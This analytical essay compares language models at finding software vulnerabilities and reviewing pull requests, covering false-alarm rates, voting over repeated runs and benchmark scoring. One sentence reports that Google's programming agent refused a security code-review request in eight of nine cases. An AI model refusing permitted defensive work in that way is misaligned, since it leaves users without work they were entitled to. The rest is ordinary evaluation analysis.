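Chunking probably explains most of the difference between Semgrep's whole-file results and Vidoc's. GPT-5.4 reported the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding in 2 of 8 runs on the whole file, but found it in 3 of 3 when it reviewed the file in pieces. A model that reads over 1,600 lines and reports the most suspicious passage can easily pick one other than the flaw. When each chunk has its own agent, a suspicious passage elsewhere in the file doesn't stop the model from reporting the flaw.

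The scoring rule matters for the same reason. In the whole-file test, Opus 4.6 never made the FreeBSD flaw its main finding, but in 7 of 8 runs it named the right function after first reporting a different bug. If every mention of the right function counted, the whole-file successes across both flaws would rise from 3 to 21 of 80. Those additional answers would be useful to a harness that checks every reported bug, but not to a user who reads only the first.

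The wording of a prompt can make a model more or less likely to report a flaw. A request to find "the vulnerability" implies that there is one, which encourages a model to report something. Vidoc asked for real issues only, which may have made GPT-5.4 less likely to report the OpenBSD flaw. Vidoc's scoring may also have been stricter, since GPT-5.4 never identified the wraparound in Semgrep's test either. The more detailed prompts in AISLE's nano-analyzer may be part of the reason GPT-OSS-20B could find the FreeBSD flaw in the full file.

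*Will It Mythos?* also tested the models in full-featured programming agents. None did better than in the basic harness, and a couple did worse. Google's agent refused the request in eight of nine cases, so its result reflected a safety policy rather than an ability to read code.

Finally, more runs give a model more chances to find a flaw. PentesterLab (2026) describes an experiment in which Aikido, a security company, ran ten models three times each on 32 recently disclosed flaws. For most models, the three runs combined found substantially more flaws than a single run. Comparing one model's single run with another's best of several therefore favours the second model, whatever their sizes.

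### The hindsight objection

Knowing the answer helps a tester direct the model, but it also biases the choice of flaws, because Mythos found every flaw in these four tests. Mythos would score 100% by construction, although nobody ran it under the same conditions. Other models get no credit for finding real flaws that Mythos missed. A replay can show that another model can recognise a particular flaw, but it can't be used to compare the two models' recall.

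The public flaws are also a tiny part of what Mythos reported. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* reports that Anthropic had collected 23,019 candidate flaws from 281 projects by 22 May 2026, and that 88 of them (0.4%) had become published advisories. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates and confirmed 91% of them, so many more are probably real. But the published flaws are the ones people checked, fixed and announced first, so they may not be typical in difficulty.

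In November 2026, Echo had Claude Mythos 5.1, GPT-5.6 Sol and the open-weight GLM-5.3 search, without a known answer, for flaws in two Java libraries and one JavaScript package. Smith (2026) reports in *Three AI Models Scanned the Same Code. Their Bug Lists Barely Overlapped* that each model ran once per project, in the same harness. Echo sells security-hardened software and a service that runs several models, so low agreement between models suits its business.

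The three models first raised 446 findings. Echo removed repeated reports, false positives, documented behaviour and problems an attacker couldn't reach, which left 121 distinct candidates (Mitchell, 2026, *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws*). Of these, 100 were each reported by only one model, 20 by two models and one by all three.

These figures give a rough idea of how one leading model would score if tested on flaws that another had found. The three lists contain 143 entries (100 + 2 × 20 + 3). Each entry could also appear on the other two lists, which makes 286 possible matches, but only 46 occurred. So when one model reported a candidate, a given other model had also reported it about 16% of the time. On average, Mythos and its rivals would all look weak on such a test.

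The overall ranking was less lopsided. IT Business Net's *Three Leading AI Models Hunted the Same Code for Vulnerabilities* (2026), which carries Echo's press release, says that Mythos had the most validated findings in total, Sol led on one project, and GLM-5.3 had some findings that the other two missed. The runs cost about $303 for Mythos, $30 for Sol and $22 for GLM-5.3.

Mythos was the only model to report one of the flaws. Yuval Saggie, a researcher at Echo, told Smith that GLM-5.3 never opened the relevant part of the code, while Sol read it but was looking for another kind of problem. A test that gave the models only the flawed function would have removed GLM-5.3's difficulty but might not have helped Sol.

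The low overlap is partly a product of the method. Two runs of the same model can also produce different lists, and Echo ran each model only once, so it can't tell how much of the disagreement is due to chance. Many of the 121 candidates may also not be real flaws, and two models are less likely to report the same false alarm than the same real flaw. Echo tested the 55 candidates that the models had rated most serious, using attacks written by GLM-5.3, one of the competing models. It confirmed 31 as serious and found 11 less harmful than claimed. The other 13 didn't work. In Semgrep's July test, by contrast, the models mostly missed the same known flaws.

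None of Echo's models is small, either. GLM-5.3 has open weights, but its predecessor, GLM-5.2, was already very large. Zhipu, which developed GLM-5.3, says the model found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). That supports the case that open-weight models can search for flaws on their own, but it has little bearing on whether a model needs to be large.

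### Can a harness do the narrowing?

AISLE accepts that it gave the models a head start, but argues that a real product would give them the same one. Fort points out that a well-designed harness selects promising code and asks about it in stages, so a model inside it normally receives short, relevant passages. On this view, giving a model an isolated function is a fair test of one component of the product.

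Semgrep, one of AISLE's main critics, provides some evidence for AISLE's position. It found that selecting interesting code with ordinary program analysis and then asking a model about it consistently beat giving the model a whole file. SC Magazine UK reports that, on access-control flaws, GPT-5.5 reached an F1 of 61% inside Semgrep's harness, while GLM 5.2, the best model without the harness, reached 39%.

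SRLabs ran a small model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, on a laptop to search two whole applications, one for finance and one for voting. Nobody had to isolate functions by hand or prompt the model during the run. With suitable scaffolding, it produced about as many findings as GLM-5 and Claude Opus 4.6, including some that neither of them reported. The number of real flaws among those findings may still differ between models.

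AISLE can answer the hindsight objection by pointing to flaws that nobody had found before. Fort cites a UC Berkeley project that tracks flaws found by AI agents and ranks AISLE first in three of its eight categories. Like AISLE's credits for finding flaws in FreeBSD and OpenSSL, the ranking is evidence for the company's system but not for any particular model.

Critics answer that AISLE did more by hand than select a function. *Are Mythos' Cyber Capabilities Overstated?*, an essay by a security tester, argues that AISLE's results don't replicate under conditions like Semgrep's. That is true of the whole-file test, but AISLE never claimed that a plain prompt on a whole file would work. The stronger objection is to the hint, because without prior knowledge of the OpenBSD flaw, there is no reason for a harness to prompt a model about wraparound in that function rather than in thousands of others.

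Cost is a weak objection to AISLE's approach, even if a harness asks a model about every part of a codebase. Splitting the FreeBSD kernel's 7.5 million lines into 58-line pieces, the size of Vidoc's chunk, and asking about each piece with 20 different hints would take about 2.6 million requests. At 2,000 tokens per request, the input would cost about $1,000 with GPT-5.4 nano and $130,000 with Mythos Preview.

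The harder problem is that nearly all of those questions would be about sound code, and a leading question can prompt a model to report a flaw that isn't there. GPT-OSS-20B reported a vulnerability in all three runs when AISLE tested it on the repaired FreeBSD function.

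## False alarms and repeated runs

Nearly all of the code in a whole-codebase search is sound, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce far more false reports than real ones. Suppose a codebase has 35,000 files, about as many as the FreeBSD kernel, and 35 of them contain a serious flaw. A model detects all 35 but also raises a false alarm on 1% of the other files. It produces about 350 false reports, so only 9% of its 385 reports are real. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, it produces about 3,500 false reports, and only 1% of its reports are real. For half of its reports to be real, its false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.1%.

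Many tests measure false alarms per function, but a file usually has several. A model that wrongly flags 1% of sound functions will flag about 10% of sound files with ten functions each (1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.096). A rate that looks excellent when functions are tested in isolation can therefore be far too high for a search.

### The repaired FreeBSD function

After Fort published AISLE's results on isolated functions, a reader, Chase Brower, pointed out that GPT-OSS-20B still reported a vulnerability in the FreeBSD function even after the flaw was fixed. Fort called this a fair test and ran the vulnerable and fixed versions through the models three times each.

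| Model | Total parameters | Found the original flaw | Wrongly flagged the repaired code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 116.8 billion | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Codestral 2508 | undisclosed | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The most common justification for a false alarm was that a negative length could get past the new check, but the length field can't hold a negative number. In a forum discussion of the results, *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found*, one commenter cited 12 false alarms in 18 runs as a sign of terrible specificity. The count is right, but the two largest models in the table produced half of the false alarms, and the discussion includes no result for Mythos on the repaired function.

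The prompt may partly explain the false alarms, since Fort concedes that it probably coaxed the models to look for vulnerabilities. In *System Over Model, Tested*, the independent tester clearbluejar, who sells a course on this kind of work, gave both versions of the function to five local models without hints. Four models, including GPT-OSS-20B, told the versions apart. The fifth, Gemma 4 31B, flagged the repaired function once, then cleared it in all six reruns.

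Inside nano-analyzer, which repeats its triage, GPT-OSS-20B cleared the repaired code in all three runs. But Fort counted a run as correct if it didn't report the repaired flaw, so false alarms elsewhere in the file didn't affect the score.

### A thousand repaired functions

Testing a model on one function can't show how often it mistakes repaired code for flawed code. Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026), both of the security company Striga, tested 68 models on 1,000 pairs of C and C++ functions in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*. Each pair contained a flawed function and its repaired version. They showed the models one version at a time, asked three times and took the majority answer.

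The last column below is the difference between the two rates before it. A model that flags flawed and unflawed code equally often scores zero.

| Model | Total parameters | Flagged flawed version | Flagged repaired version | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.3 | undisclosed | 78.4% | 56.7% | 21.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | 76.5% | 56.0% | 20.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | undisclosed | 71.0% | 55.2% | 15.8 |
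| Qwen3-14B | 14 billion | 58.8% | 44.7% | 14.1 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20.9 billion | 76.4% | 63.7% | 12.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 84.3% | 71.7% | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 93.0% | 83.8% | 9.2 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 billion | 99.2% | 99.0% | 0.2 |

Qwen3.6-27B did about as well as the best closed model, and GPT-OSS-20B did as well as DeepSeek R1, which has 32 times as many total parameters. For 37 of the 68 models, the difference was too small to distinguish from zero. Of the seven models that Cichoń and Dmitruk ran through an API, GPT-5.2 had the highest F1, 67%. A program that flagged every function would also score 67%, because half of the functions are flawed.

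Size did help within the Qwen3 family. The difference rose from 3.3 points for the 1.7B model to 9.6 for the 4B, 12.2 for the 8B and 14.1 for the 14B. But the three ordinary Ministral-3 models, which range from 3B to 14B, all scored within half a point of zero. Greater size seems to help on this problem only if the model has had the right training.

Security training didn't reliably teach models to tell flawed code from repaired code. The seven security-tuned models scored between −3 and +4 points. One of them, a version of Qwen3-4B trained with reinforcement learning to detect vulnerabilities, flagged 96% of all functions. Ordinary Qwen3-4B flagged 40% and was better at distinguishing flawed code from repaired code.

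These false-alarm rates are probably higher than for typical code, because repaired functions closely resemble flawed ones and so are unusually hard to recognise as sound. Some pairs also can't be judged without seeing the rest of the program. In *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?*, Dahiya, Nehra and colleagues (2026) found that six closed models wrongly flagged 15% to 46% of the sound functions in a more mixed set of C, Java and Python code. Their own specialised model, built on an 80-billion-parameter open model, wrongly flagged 9.7%.

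The specialised model found about 85% of the flaws and wrongly flagged 7 of the 72 sound functions (9.7%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 92% of the flaws but wrongly flagged 43% of the sound functions. This suggests that the right training can make a model more cautious, although the test included only 72 sound functions and the researchers' company, SuperIntel, develops the specialised model. A false-alarm rate of 9.7% per file would still leave precision at about 1% in the 35,000-file example.

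### Harmless code that looks dangerous

AISLE's test on a short Java program seems to show that smaller models raise fewer false alarms. The program puts three values in a list: a fixed value, the user's input and another fixed value. It deletes the first, then reads the second of the two that remain. The database query therefore receives a fixed value, although the code looks as if it passes on the user's input.

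Fort gave the program to more than 25 models and describes the results as close to inverse scaling, where performance falls as models get larger. For example, GPT-OSS-20B passed, while GPT-OSS-120B, GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed.

The full results don't support a rule about size. Several small models failed too, including GPT-5.4 nano, GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3 Haiku. DeepSeek R1, one of the largest open models in the test, was right in all four of its runs, and Kimi K2 was also right. Of the two GPT-OSS models in AISLE's tests, only the smaller was right about the Java program, and only the larger was right about the repaired FreeBSD function. Taken alone, these two tests would suggest opposite conclusions about size.

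Every model read the same program, so the test is a sample of one. A model can pass by tracing the list or because it tends to call code safe, and most of the models answered only once. Some models gave inconsistent answers across repeated runs. OpenAI's o4-mini was right in one run of three, and Qwen3-32B in three of four. Some marks also depended on judgement. Claude Sonnet 4.6 traced the list correctly but opened with a warning of a critical flaw, and Fort graded the answer as borderline.

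Fort first ran the test in May 2025 and added newer models later, so the results mix model generations. Claude Opus 4.6, released after the original test, passes. To show that smaller models are better, a tester would need to run models from the same family and generation on many different harmless programs, and also on flawed programs to catch the models that call everything safe.

### What repeated runs can do

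Large and small models both give inconsistent answers about security flaws when a run is repeated. *Evaluating LLMs for Real-World Web Vulnerability Detection* (2026) found that no model, including Claude and OpenAI's Codex, gave consistent results across three identical runs. Small models can be especially inconsistent. In *Adaptive Hierarchical Evaluation of LLMs and SAST tools for CWE Prediction* (2026), Qwen2.5-Coder-7B gave the same answer three times for 72% of the cases in one dataset, but only 21% in a more varied one.

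Running a model several times can turn this instability into an advantage, but the effect depends on how the harness combines the answers. Suppose a model detects a real flaw in two-thirds of runs and raises a false alarm on a sound file in 10%, and each run is an independent chance. With p as the chance of a report in one run, the chances over three runs are:

At least one report: 1 − (1 − p)^3

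At least two reports: 3p^2(1 − p) + p^3

If the harness accepts a report from any of the three runs, it finds the flaw 96% of the time and flags a sound file 27% of the time. If it requires two runs to agree, the figures are 74% and 3%. In the example with 35 flawed files among 35,000, the rules produce these totals:

| Rule | Real flaws found | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One run | 23 of 35 | 3,500 | 0.7% |
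| Any of three runs | 34 of 35 | 9,500 | 0.4% |
| Two of three | 26 of 35 | 980 | 2.6% |
| All three | 10 of 35 | 35 | 23% |

The two-of-three vote improves on a single run in both respects, but only because the model finds the flaw more than half the time. If the model found the flaw in only a third of runs, the vote would find it 26% of the time, less often than a single run would.

A larger experiment shows how much repetition can add. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) describes a scanner that uses rules drawn from past security fixes to pick out suspicious places in a program. GPT-5 mini then judged the same 8,115 places in Pillow, an image-processing library, ten times. Each run reported between 125 and 147 of them, and the ten runs together reported 243. Of those, 56 appeared in every run and 55 in only one.

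Five of the places contained flaws that Pillow's developers later disclosed. A typical run reported one of the five, and the ten runs together found four. But more runs could not find 16 other disclosed flaws, because the scanner's rules had already missed or discarded them.

The researchers also ran larger models once each on the same places. One GPT-5 mini run covered 78% of what GPT-5.5 reported, almost exactly the overlap between two GPT-5 mini runs. On this narrow job, the larger model's results were much like those of another run of the smaller one, but cost about $900 instead of $161. Nobody confirmed the extra reports, and both models can report the same false alarm.

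### When the same mistake comes back

These calculations assume independent errors. If a model raises false alarms on the same 10% of files without flaws every time, requiring two or even all three of the runs to agree removes none of the 3,500 false alarms. GPT-OSS-20B made this kind of error when it flagged the repaired FreeBSD function in all three runs.

Most cases lie somewhere between independent errors and identical ones. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), which concerns competition mathematics, gives a formula for the number of independent votes that N runs are worth:

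effective votes = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × r)

When r, the average correlation between the errors of two runs, is 0.3, eight runs are worth 2.6 independent votes. Each additional run adds less, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3.

In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0*, Tal, Kloos and colleagues (2026) measured how often security reports recur across repeated runs. They work for Snyk, which sells a code scanner, and they used the scanner's findings as the reference. Five configurations of Claude models reviewed ten small JavaScript projects five times each. Of the reported flaws that the scanner had also found, 85% appeared in all five of a configuration's runs. Of the 161 reports that did not match a scanner finding, only 14% appeared in all five runs and half appeared just once. Keeping only reports that appeared in at least three of the five runs would have removed 65% of the unmatched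 reports and kept at least 85% of the matching ones.

That is a useful filter, but two of the extra reports show its limits. In one project, a function writes a database query to a log but never runs it, yet the Claude models reported a database vulnerability there in all 25 runs. In another project, all 25 runs reported a database flaw that the scanner had missed and that Tal and colleagues think is probably real. Because the votes were unanimous in both cases, voting couldn't separate the false alarm from the probable flaw.

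Voting between different models may not correct their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that when models erred, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84%, below the best single model's 91%.

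Giving copies of one model different roles can also fail. *MultiVer* (Rajan, 2026) built a system around Claude Opus 4.5 with separate agents for security, correctness, performance and style. When a warning from either the security or the correctness agent was enough to flag a sample, the system flagged 83% of flawed Python samples and 85% of repaired ones. With a weighted vote of all four agents, it flagged 38% and 35%. The vote greatly reduced the number of flags, but in both versions a flag was almost no help in telling flawed code from repaired code.

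### Rerunning nano-analyzer and adding a check

*System Over Model, Tested* describes an independent rerun of nano-analyzer on about 50 FreeBSD files, some 20,000 lines, including the file with the flaw Mythos had found. With Gemma 4 31B, the scanner flagged 157 possible flaws and accepted 30 after triage. The tester checked all 30 against the source code and found one real defect, a precision of about 3%. That defect could make the system lock up, but it was unrelated to the Mythos flaw. At the same rate, a scan of the whole kernel would produce about 20,000 false reports, although network code may attract more of them than most code.

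The flaw that Mythos had found wasn't among the 30. In that run, Gemma wrongly identified a length check in the function and ruled out the flaw before triage. In repeat scans of the file, Gemma found the flaw in all 17 runs. GPT-OSS-20B detected it in the first scan, but only one of three triage rounds confirmed it, so the vote rejected it. Repeated triage kept it 11 times out of 14. A single run would have given a misleading picture of both models, particularly Gemma.

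Reruns recovered the missed flaw but did not remove the 29 false reports. To filter those out, the tester added a stage in which the same model traces each accepted report back to a point where outside data enters the program, searches for the code that calls the function, and checks whether an attacker controls the value in question. If not, the model rejects the report. This stage cut the number of accepted reports from 30 to 5 for Gemma and from 21 to 4 for GPT-OSS-20B.

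Because the target flaw wasn't among Gemma's 30 reports, the tester gave the new stage a separate report of it. The stage kept that report in all five runs. One diagram in the post includes the flaw among the five survivors, which makes the combined result look better than it was. No single run went from the 50 files to a short list containing the flaw. The tester also says the survivors still need checking by hand, and doesn't say whether the one real defect was among them.

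Even so, a check that removed five-sixths of the false reports in the 35,000-file example and kept every real one would raise precision from 9% to 38% at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and from 1% to 6% at a rate of 10%. Such a check works better than another vote because the model answers a different question using code it wasn't given before. It should also help with Snyk's logging function, because looking up the function would show that it never runs the query.

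### Whether size or checking makes reports reliable

Reviewers confirmed about nine in ten of the Mythos reports they checked, which is the best evidence that a large model can be precise. Anthropic gives a similar figure, 90.6%, for the 1,752 reports that Mythos had rated high or critical, and says 62.4% were as serious as that rating implied. These rates are far better than one real defect in 30. But Mythos was working in a harness with its own checks, so the 90.6% doesn't show how often the model alone would flag sound code.

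Results on a single project can also be much worse. *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), by the lead developer of the widely used data transfer program curl, describes a Mythos scan that listed five "confirmed" vulnerabilities. The curl team accepted one. Three were false alarms and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The scan also described about twenty bugs that it didn't class as vulnerabilities, and barely any of those were false alarms. According to the scan's notes, it had rechecked every finding against the source code before recording it, so even a model of this class still needed human review after an extra check.

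Running a program is a stronger check than rereading its code. The scanner in *The History Is the Detector* also searched 14 other projects, and agents then tried to reproduce the behaviour described in 2,125 of its reports by running working copies of the software. They rejected 1,099 reports, obtained evidence of the reported behaviour for 644, and couldn't settle the other 382. Another 808 reports hadn't been tested yet, because each attempt takes time and computing power. So a model that raises fewer false alarms saves money, even when a later check would catch them.

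Within a well-trained family such as Qwen3, larger models are somewhat more reliable, but across developers, size is a poor guide to whether a model will flag sound code as flawed. Checks that bring in new evidence have a better record of removing false alarms, and small models can carry out at least some of them. The evidence for these checks is weakest on recall. The reachability stage has passed a test on one known flaw, and a check that rejects five-sixths of false reports is not worth using if it also rejects many of the real ones.

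## Reviewing ordinary pull requests

Most code review covers ordinary changes to a program rather than searching for security flaws. A developer who wants to change a shared program opens a pull request, which contains a description of the change and a diff, the lines added and removed. A reviewer reads the diff and comments on anything that needs fixing before the change is accepted, such as a logic error, a missing check or a slow database query. Testers have published many rankings of models on this task, which makes it a good test of whether a model's size, price or openness predicts its rank.

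### How testers score a comment

A tester collects past pull requests and a list of the known bugs in each. The model reviews each pull request, and a second language model, the judge, compares the first model's comments with the list. A comment counts as correct if it describes a listed bug and as a false alarm otherwise.

The result depends heavily on the list of bugs used. Several testers share a list covering 50 pull requests from five open-source projects: Sentry, Grafana, Keycloak, Discourse and Cal.com. Greptile, which sells a code reviewer, started it by tracing 50 bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the bugs. Augment, another vendor, added more bugs, and the AI company Martian revised the list to 136 bugs.

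Zhang, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *CodeReviewBench*, compared that list with the comments of 20 review tools. They found 41 concerns that at least three kinds of tool had raised but the list lacked, and many of those they inspected were genuine bugs. A tool that reports one of these bugs loses precision because the bug isn't on the list. A later version of the list has 173 bugs, according to Qodo's *AI code review benchmarks*. Most of the *CodeReviewBench* researchers work at Martian, and two work for Greptile and Augment, whose tools the benchmark ranks.

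Martian also scores tools without a list, by following more than 500,000 real pull requests and counting a comment as correct if the developer then fixed what it described. For the 11 tools scored both ways, the two rankings by precision were similar, with a rank correlation of 0.69 (1 means identical rankings and 0 means unrelated ones). The two rankings by F1 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.05. Which tool comes first on F1 therefore depends on whether outside experts or the program's own developers decide what is worth fixing.

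### Claude Haiku 4.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.6

*Bigger Isn't Always Better* (Kumar, Bararia and Raj, 2026) tested five models on 150 code changes. For 100 of them, a program planted a known kind of bug, such as a missing null check, in one of eight code templates. The other 50 were real bug fixes from popular projects such as React and Flask. The first stage of scoring matched the models' comments to bugs by file, line and type, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged the unclear cases. Raj works at VibeOps, which offers automated code review, and every model ran with VibeOps's prompt.

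| Model | F1, 100 planted bugs | F1, 50 real changes | F1, all 150 | Comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.7% | 6.6% | 36.5% | 186 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79.6% | 5.0% | 34.3% | 135 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 75.3% | 3.8% | 32.6% | 118 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 80.4% | 0.7% | 32.2% | 100 |
| GLM-5 Turbo | 77.4% | 0.8% | 31.0% | 71 |

Claude Haiku's reviews cost less than a third as much as Claude Sonnet's. Over all 150 changes, Haiku had higher recall (29.3% against 24.8%) and lower precision (48.6% against 55.8%). When Kumar and colleagues gave severe bugs more weight, Sonnet led 54.3% to 48.5%. They also ran both models on Martian's 50 pull requests, where Haiku's lead in F1 was larger, at 36.4% to 27.1%.

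The paper's title is about size, but both Claude models are closed and their sizes are undisclosed. Haiku's lower tier suggests that it is smaller, but we don't know by how much. The overall lead of 2.2 points is also small. GPT-5.4 mini's score on 100 planted bugs differed by more than twice that between two of the paper's experiments (80.6% and 75.3%).

### Commenting more can raise the score

A model reviewing code usually finds more possible bugs than are worth reporting, so it needs a threshold for which ones to report. Suppose a set of changes contains 10 bugs, and the model finds 5 possible bugs that are each 80% likely to be real and 10 that are each 40% likely. If it reports only the first 5, it gets 4 right, for a precision of 80%, a recall of 40% and an F1 of 53%. If it reports all 15, it gets 8 right. Its precision falls to 53%, but its recall rises to 80% and its F1 to 64%. Lowering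 the threshold raises the F1 without making the model any better at reading code.

This effect is strongest when scores are low, as they are in most code review tests. F1 can also be written this way:

F1 = 2 × correct comments ÷ (all comments + known bugs)

An extra comment raises F1 if its chance of being right is more than half the current F1. Sonnet's F1 on Martian's list is 27.1%, so a comment with a 14% chance of being right would improve its score, but few developers would want to read comments that are wrong six times out of seven.

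The comment counts fit this explanation. On Martian's pull requests, Sonnet made 85 comments, of which 30 were right, and Haiku made 172, of which 56 were right. Haiku's 87 additional comments yielded 26 more right ones, a success rate of 30%, slightly below Sonnet's average of 35%. If Sonnet had reported the next 87 possible problems it found and been right about 30% of them, it would have matched Haiku's totals.

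Nobody has tested whether Sonnet could do that, so Haiku may still be the better reviewer. Opus rated Haiku's comments as more specific and its suggested fixes as better. A direct test would have both models rank the possible bugs they identify, then compare how many actual bugs each finds in the same number of comments.

Haiku shows the same tendency in other tests. *SWE-PRBench* (Kumar, 2026), by an independent researcher, compared eight models with human reviewers on 100 pull requests. Given only the diff and a summary, Haiku raised 30.6% of the issues that the human reviewers had raised, and Sonnet raised 29.7%. But 35% of Haiku's comments made false claims about the code or referred to code that wasn't there, against 23% of Sonnet's. The two models were statistically tied on the combined score.

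*From Static to Dynamic* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 2,269 reviews in which developers had revised their code over several rounds. Haiku had the highest F1 at 55.1%, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at 54.2%. Haiku again had higher recall (63.0% against 56.1%) but lower precision (57.9% against 62.2%).

A high threshold doesn't explain every low score, however. Kimi K2 and Qwen3-Max, which have about a trillion parameters each, came last in that test with F1 scores of 37.3% and 35.7%. They had the lowest precision of the seven models as well as the lowest recall. Zheng and colleagues attribute their low scores to cautious commenting, but caution should raise precision. The two models were worse at this task despite their size, though part of Qwen3-Max's result may be due to a technical fault, since its F1 was around 40% in four programming languages and 15% in the fifth.

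### Problems with the real changes and the combined models

Kumar and colleagues conclude that tests with planted bugs exaggerate ability by up to twelve times, because Haiku's F1 fell from 84.7% on planted bugs to 6.6% on real changes. The way they built the real cases may account for much of that fall. Each case was a bug fix, and they counted the code it removed or changed as the bug's location. A model that correctly found nothing wrong with the fix would therefore be scored as missing every listed bug.

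Kumar and colleagues extracted the list automatically, and they acknowledge that it may also include refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does. Their counts imply about 340 listed bugs. The 100 planted cases have one bug each, which leaves about 240 for the 50 real changes, or nearly five per fix. Greptile avoids the first problem by going back to the change that introduced the bug. Haiku scored 36.4% on Martian's list, which grew out of Greptile's.

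Another result can't be right as published. Kumar and colleagues tested whether models complement each other by combining Haiku's findings with those of a second model, keeping everything that either one reported. They give recall as 29.3% for Haiku alone and 22.6% for Haiku and Sonnet together, but a set that keeps everything Haiku found can't have lower recall than Haiku alone.

The paper's breakdown by programming language suggests what happened. Haiku's counts for the three languages add up to 61 of 349 bugs, for a recall of 17.5% and an F1 of 28%. Those figures probably leave out the matches that the judge decided. If the union's figures do too, adding Sonnet raised recall from 17.5% to 22.6% and F1 from 28% to 33%. That would reverse the paper's conclusion that combining models doesn't help, and it would fit the low overlap between the three models Echo ran on the same code.

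### Thirteen models ranked by price

*Which Model Reviews Code Best?* (Alrifai, 2026) ranks 13 models for Factory, which sells a coding agent that reviews code. Each model reviewed 50 pull requests at least three times, with the same prompt and at high reasoning effort. Factory's *Review Benchmark* reports 167 known bugs.

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per pull request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
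| GPT-5.2 | closed | 65.0% | 57.6% | 60.5% | $1.25 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | closed | 58.1% | 61.8% | 59.8% | $3.11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 62.6% | 47.3% | 57.4% | $1.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | closed | 62.1% | 54.2% | 55.9% | $4.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | open | 63.5% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | closed | 62.7% | 50.8% | 55.7% | $1.69 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 55.4% | 49.4% | 52.1% | $2.04 |
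| Kimi K2.5 | open | 71.5% | 40.7% | 51.9% | $0.41 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | closed | 56.6% | 48.1% | 51.5% | $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | closed | 60.1% | 42.8% | 49.5% | $0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 47.5% | 48.4% | 47.9% | $5.63 |
| GPT-5.4 | closed | 59.6% | 41.8% | 47.5% | $2.01 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | open | 59.1% | 43.7% | 45.6% | $0.15 |

Price only weakly predicts this ranking. The rank correlation between cost and F1 is 0.30, and Alrifai calculates that cost explains about 21% of the variation in quality. GPT-5.5, the most expensive model, came eleventh. Without GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, the correlation would be 0.73. Dropping the worst exceptions always strengthens a correlation, but a change this large shows that the result depends heavily on two models.

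Alrifai explains both exceptions by how readily the models comment. GPT-5.4 comments too little and misses bugs, while nearly half of GPT-5.5's comments are false alarms. GPT-5.4 mini beat the full GPT-5.4 as Haiku beat Sonnet, with higher recall and slightly lower precision. Google's more expensive model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 2.6 points higher than Gemini 3 Flash.

The three open-weight models came fifth, eighth and last of the 13 tested. Their average F1 was 51.1%, against 53.8% for the ten closed models. Scores varied much more within each group, by 10 points among the open models and 13 among the closed ones. Size doesn't explain the order of the open models either. Kimi K2.5 has a trillion total parameters, 32 billion of them active, according to Kilo, a company that sells a coding tool. It still came behind GLM-5.1, whose successor, GLM 5.2, has roughly 750 billion. Kimi K2.5 had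 the highest precision of all the models and the lowest recall, so it may have a high threshold for flagging problems.

Differences between adjacent ranks in the table mean little. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of up to 4.9 points, and Sonnet's listed F1 is higher than the figure of about 54% that its listed precision and recall give. Factory used the same five projects as Martian and probably most of the same pull requests, so agreement between the two benchmarks isn't independent confirmation.

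### What models report in production

In *The State of Open-Weight Models in AI Code Review Workflows*, Kondrashov analysed 10,643 reviews that Kilo's customers ran between 22 June and 23 July 2026. The reviews produced 7,083 findings. Kilo offers access to more than 500 open and closed models, and its parent company signed a public letter supporting open-weight models.

| Model | Weights | Reviews | Findings per review | Critical findings per review |
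|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.7 Code | open | 307 | 1.23 | 0.179 |
| Grok 4.5 | closed | 233 | 0.86 | 0.176 |
| Laguna M.1 | open | 346 | 0.60 | 0.171 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, latest version | closed | 1,391 | 0.68 | 0.079 |
| GLM 5.2, through Zhipu | open | 739 | 0.60 | 0.041 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | closed | 274 | 1.61 | 0.026 |
| GLM 5.2, latest version | open | 2,186 | 0.56 | 0.020 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 157 | 0.26 | 0.019 |

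Kilo's *We analyzed 10,643 AI code reviews* reports that two of the top three models for critical findings had open weights, and that the spread within the open group was wider than the average difference between the groups. In the full figures for 13 model versions, open models ranged from 0.020 to 0.179 critical findings per review. The group averages were 0.048 for open models and 0.078 for closed ones when weighted by the number of reviews, and almost equal when each version counts once.

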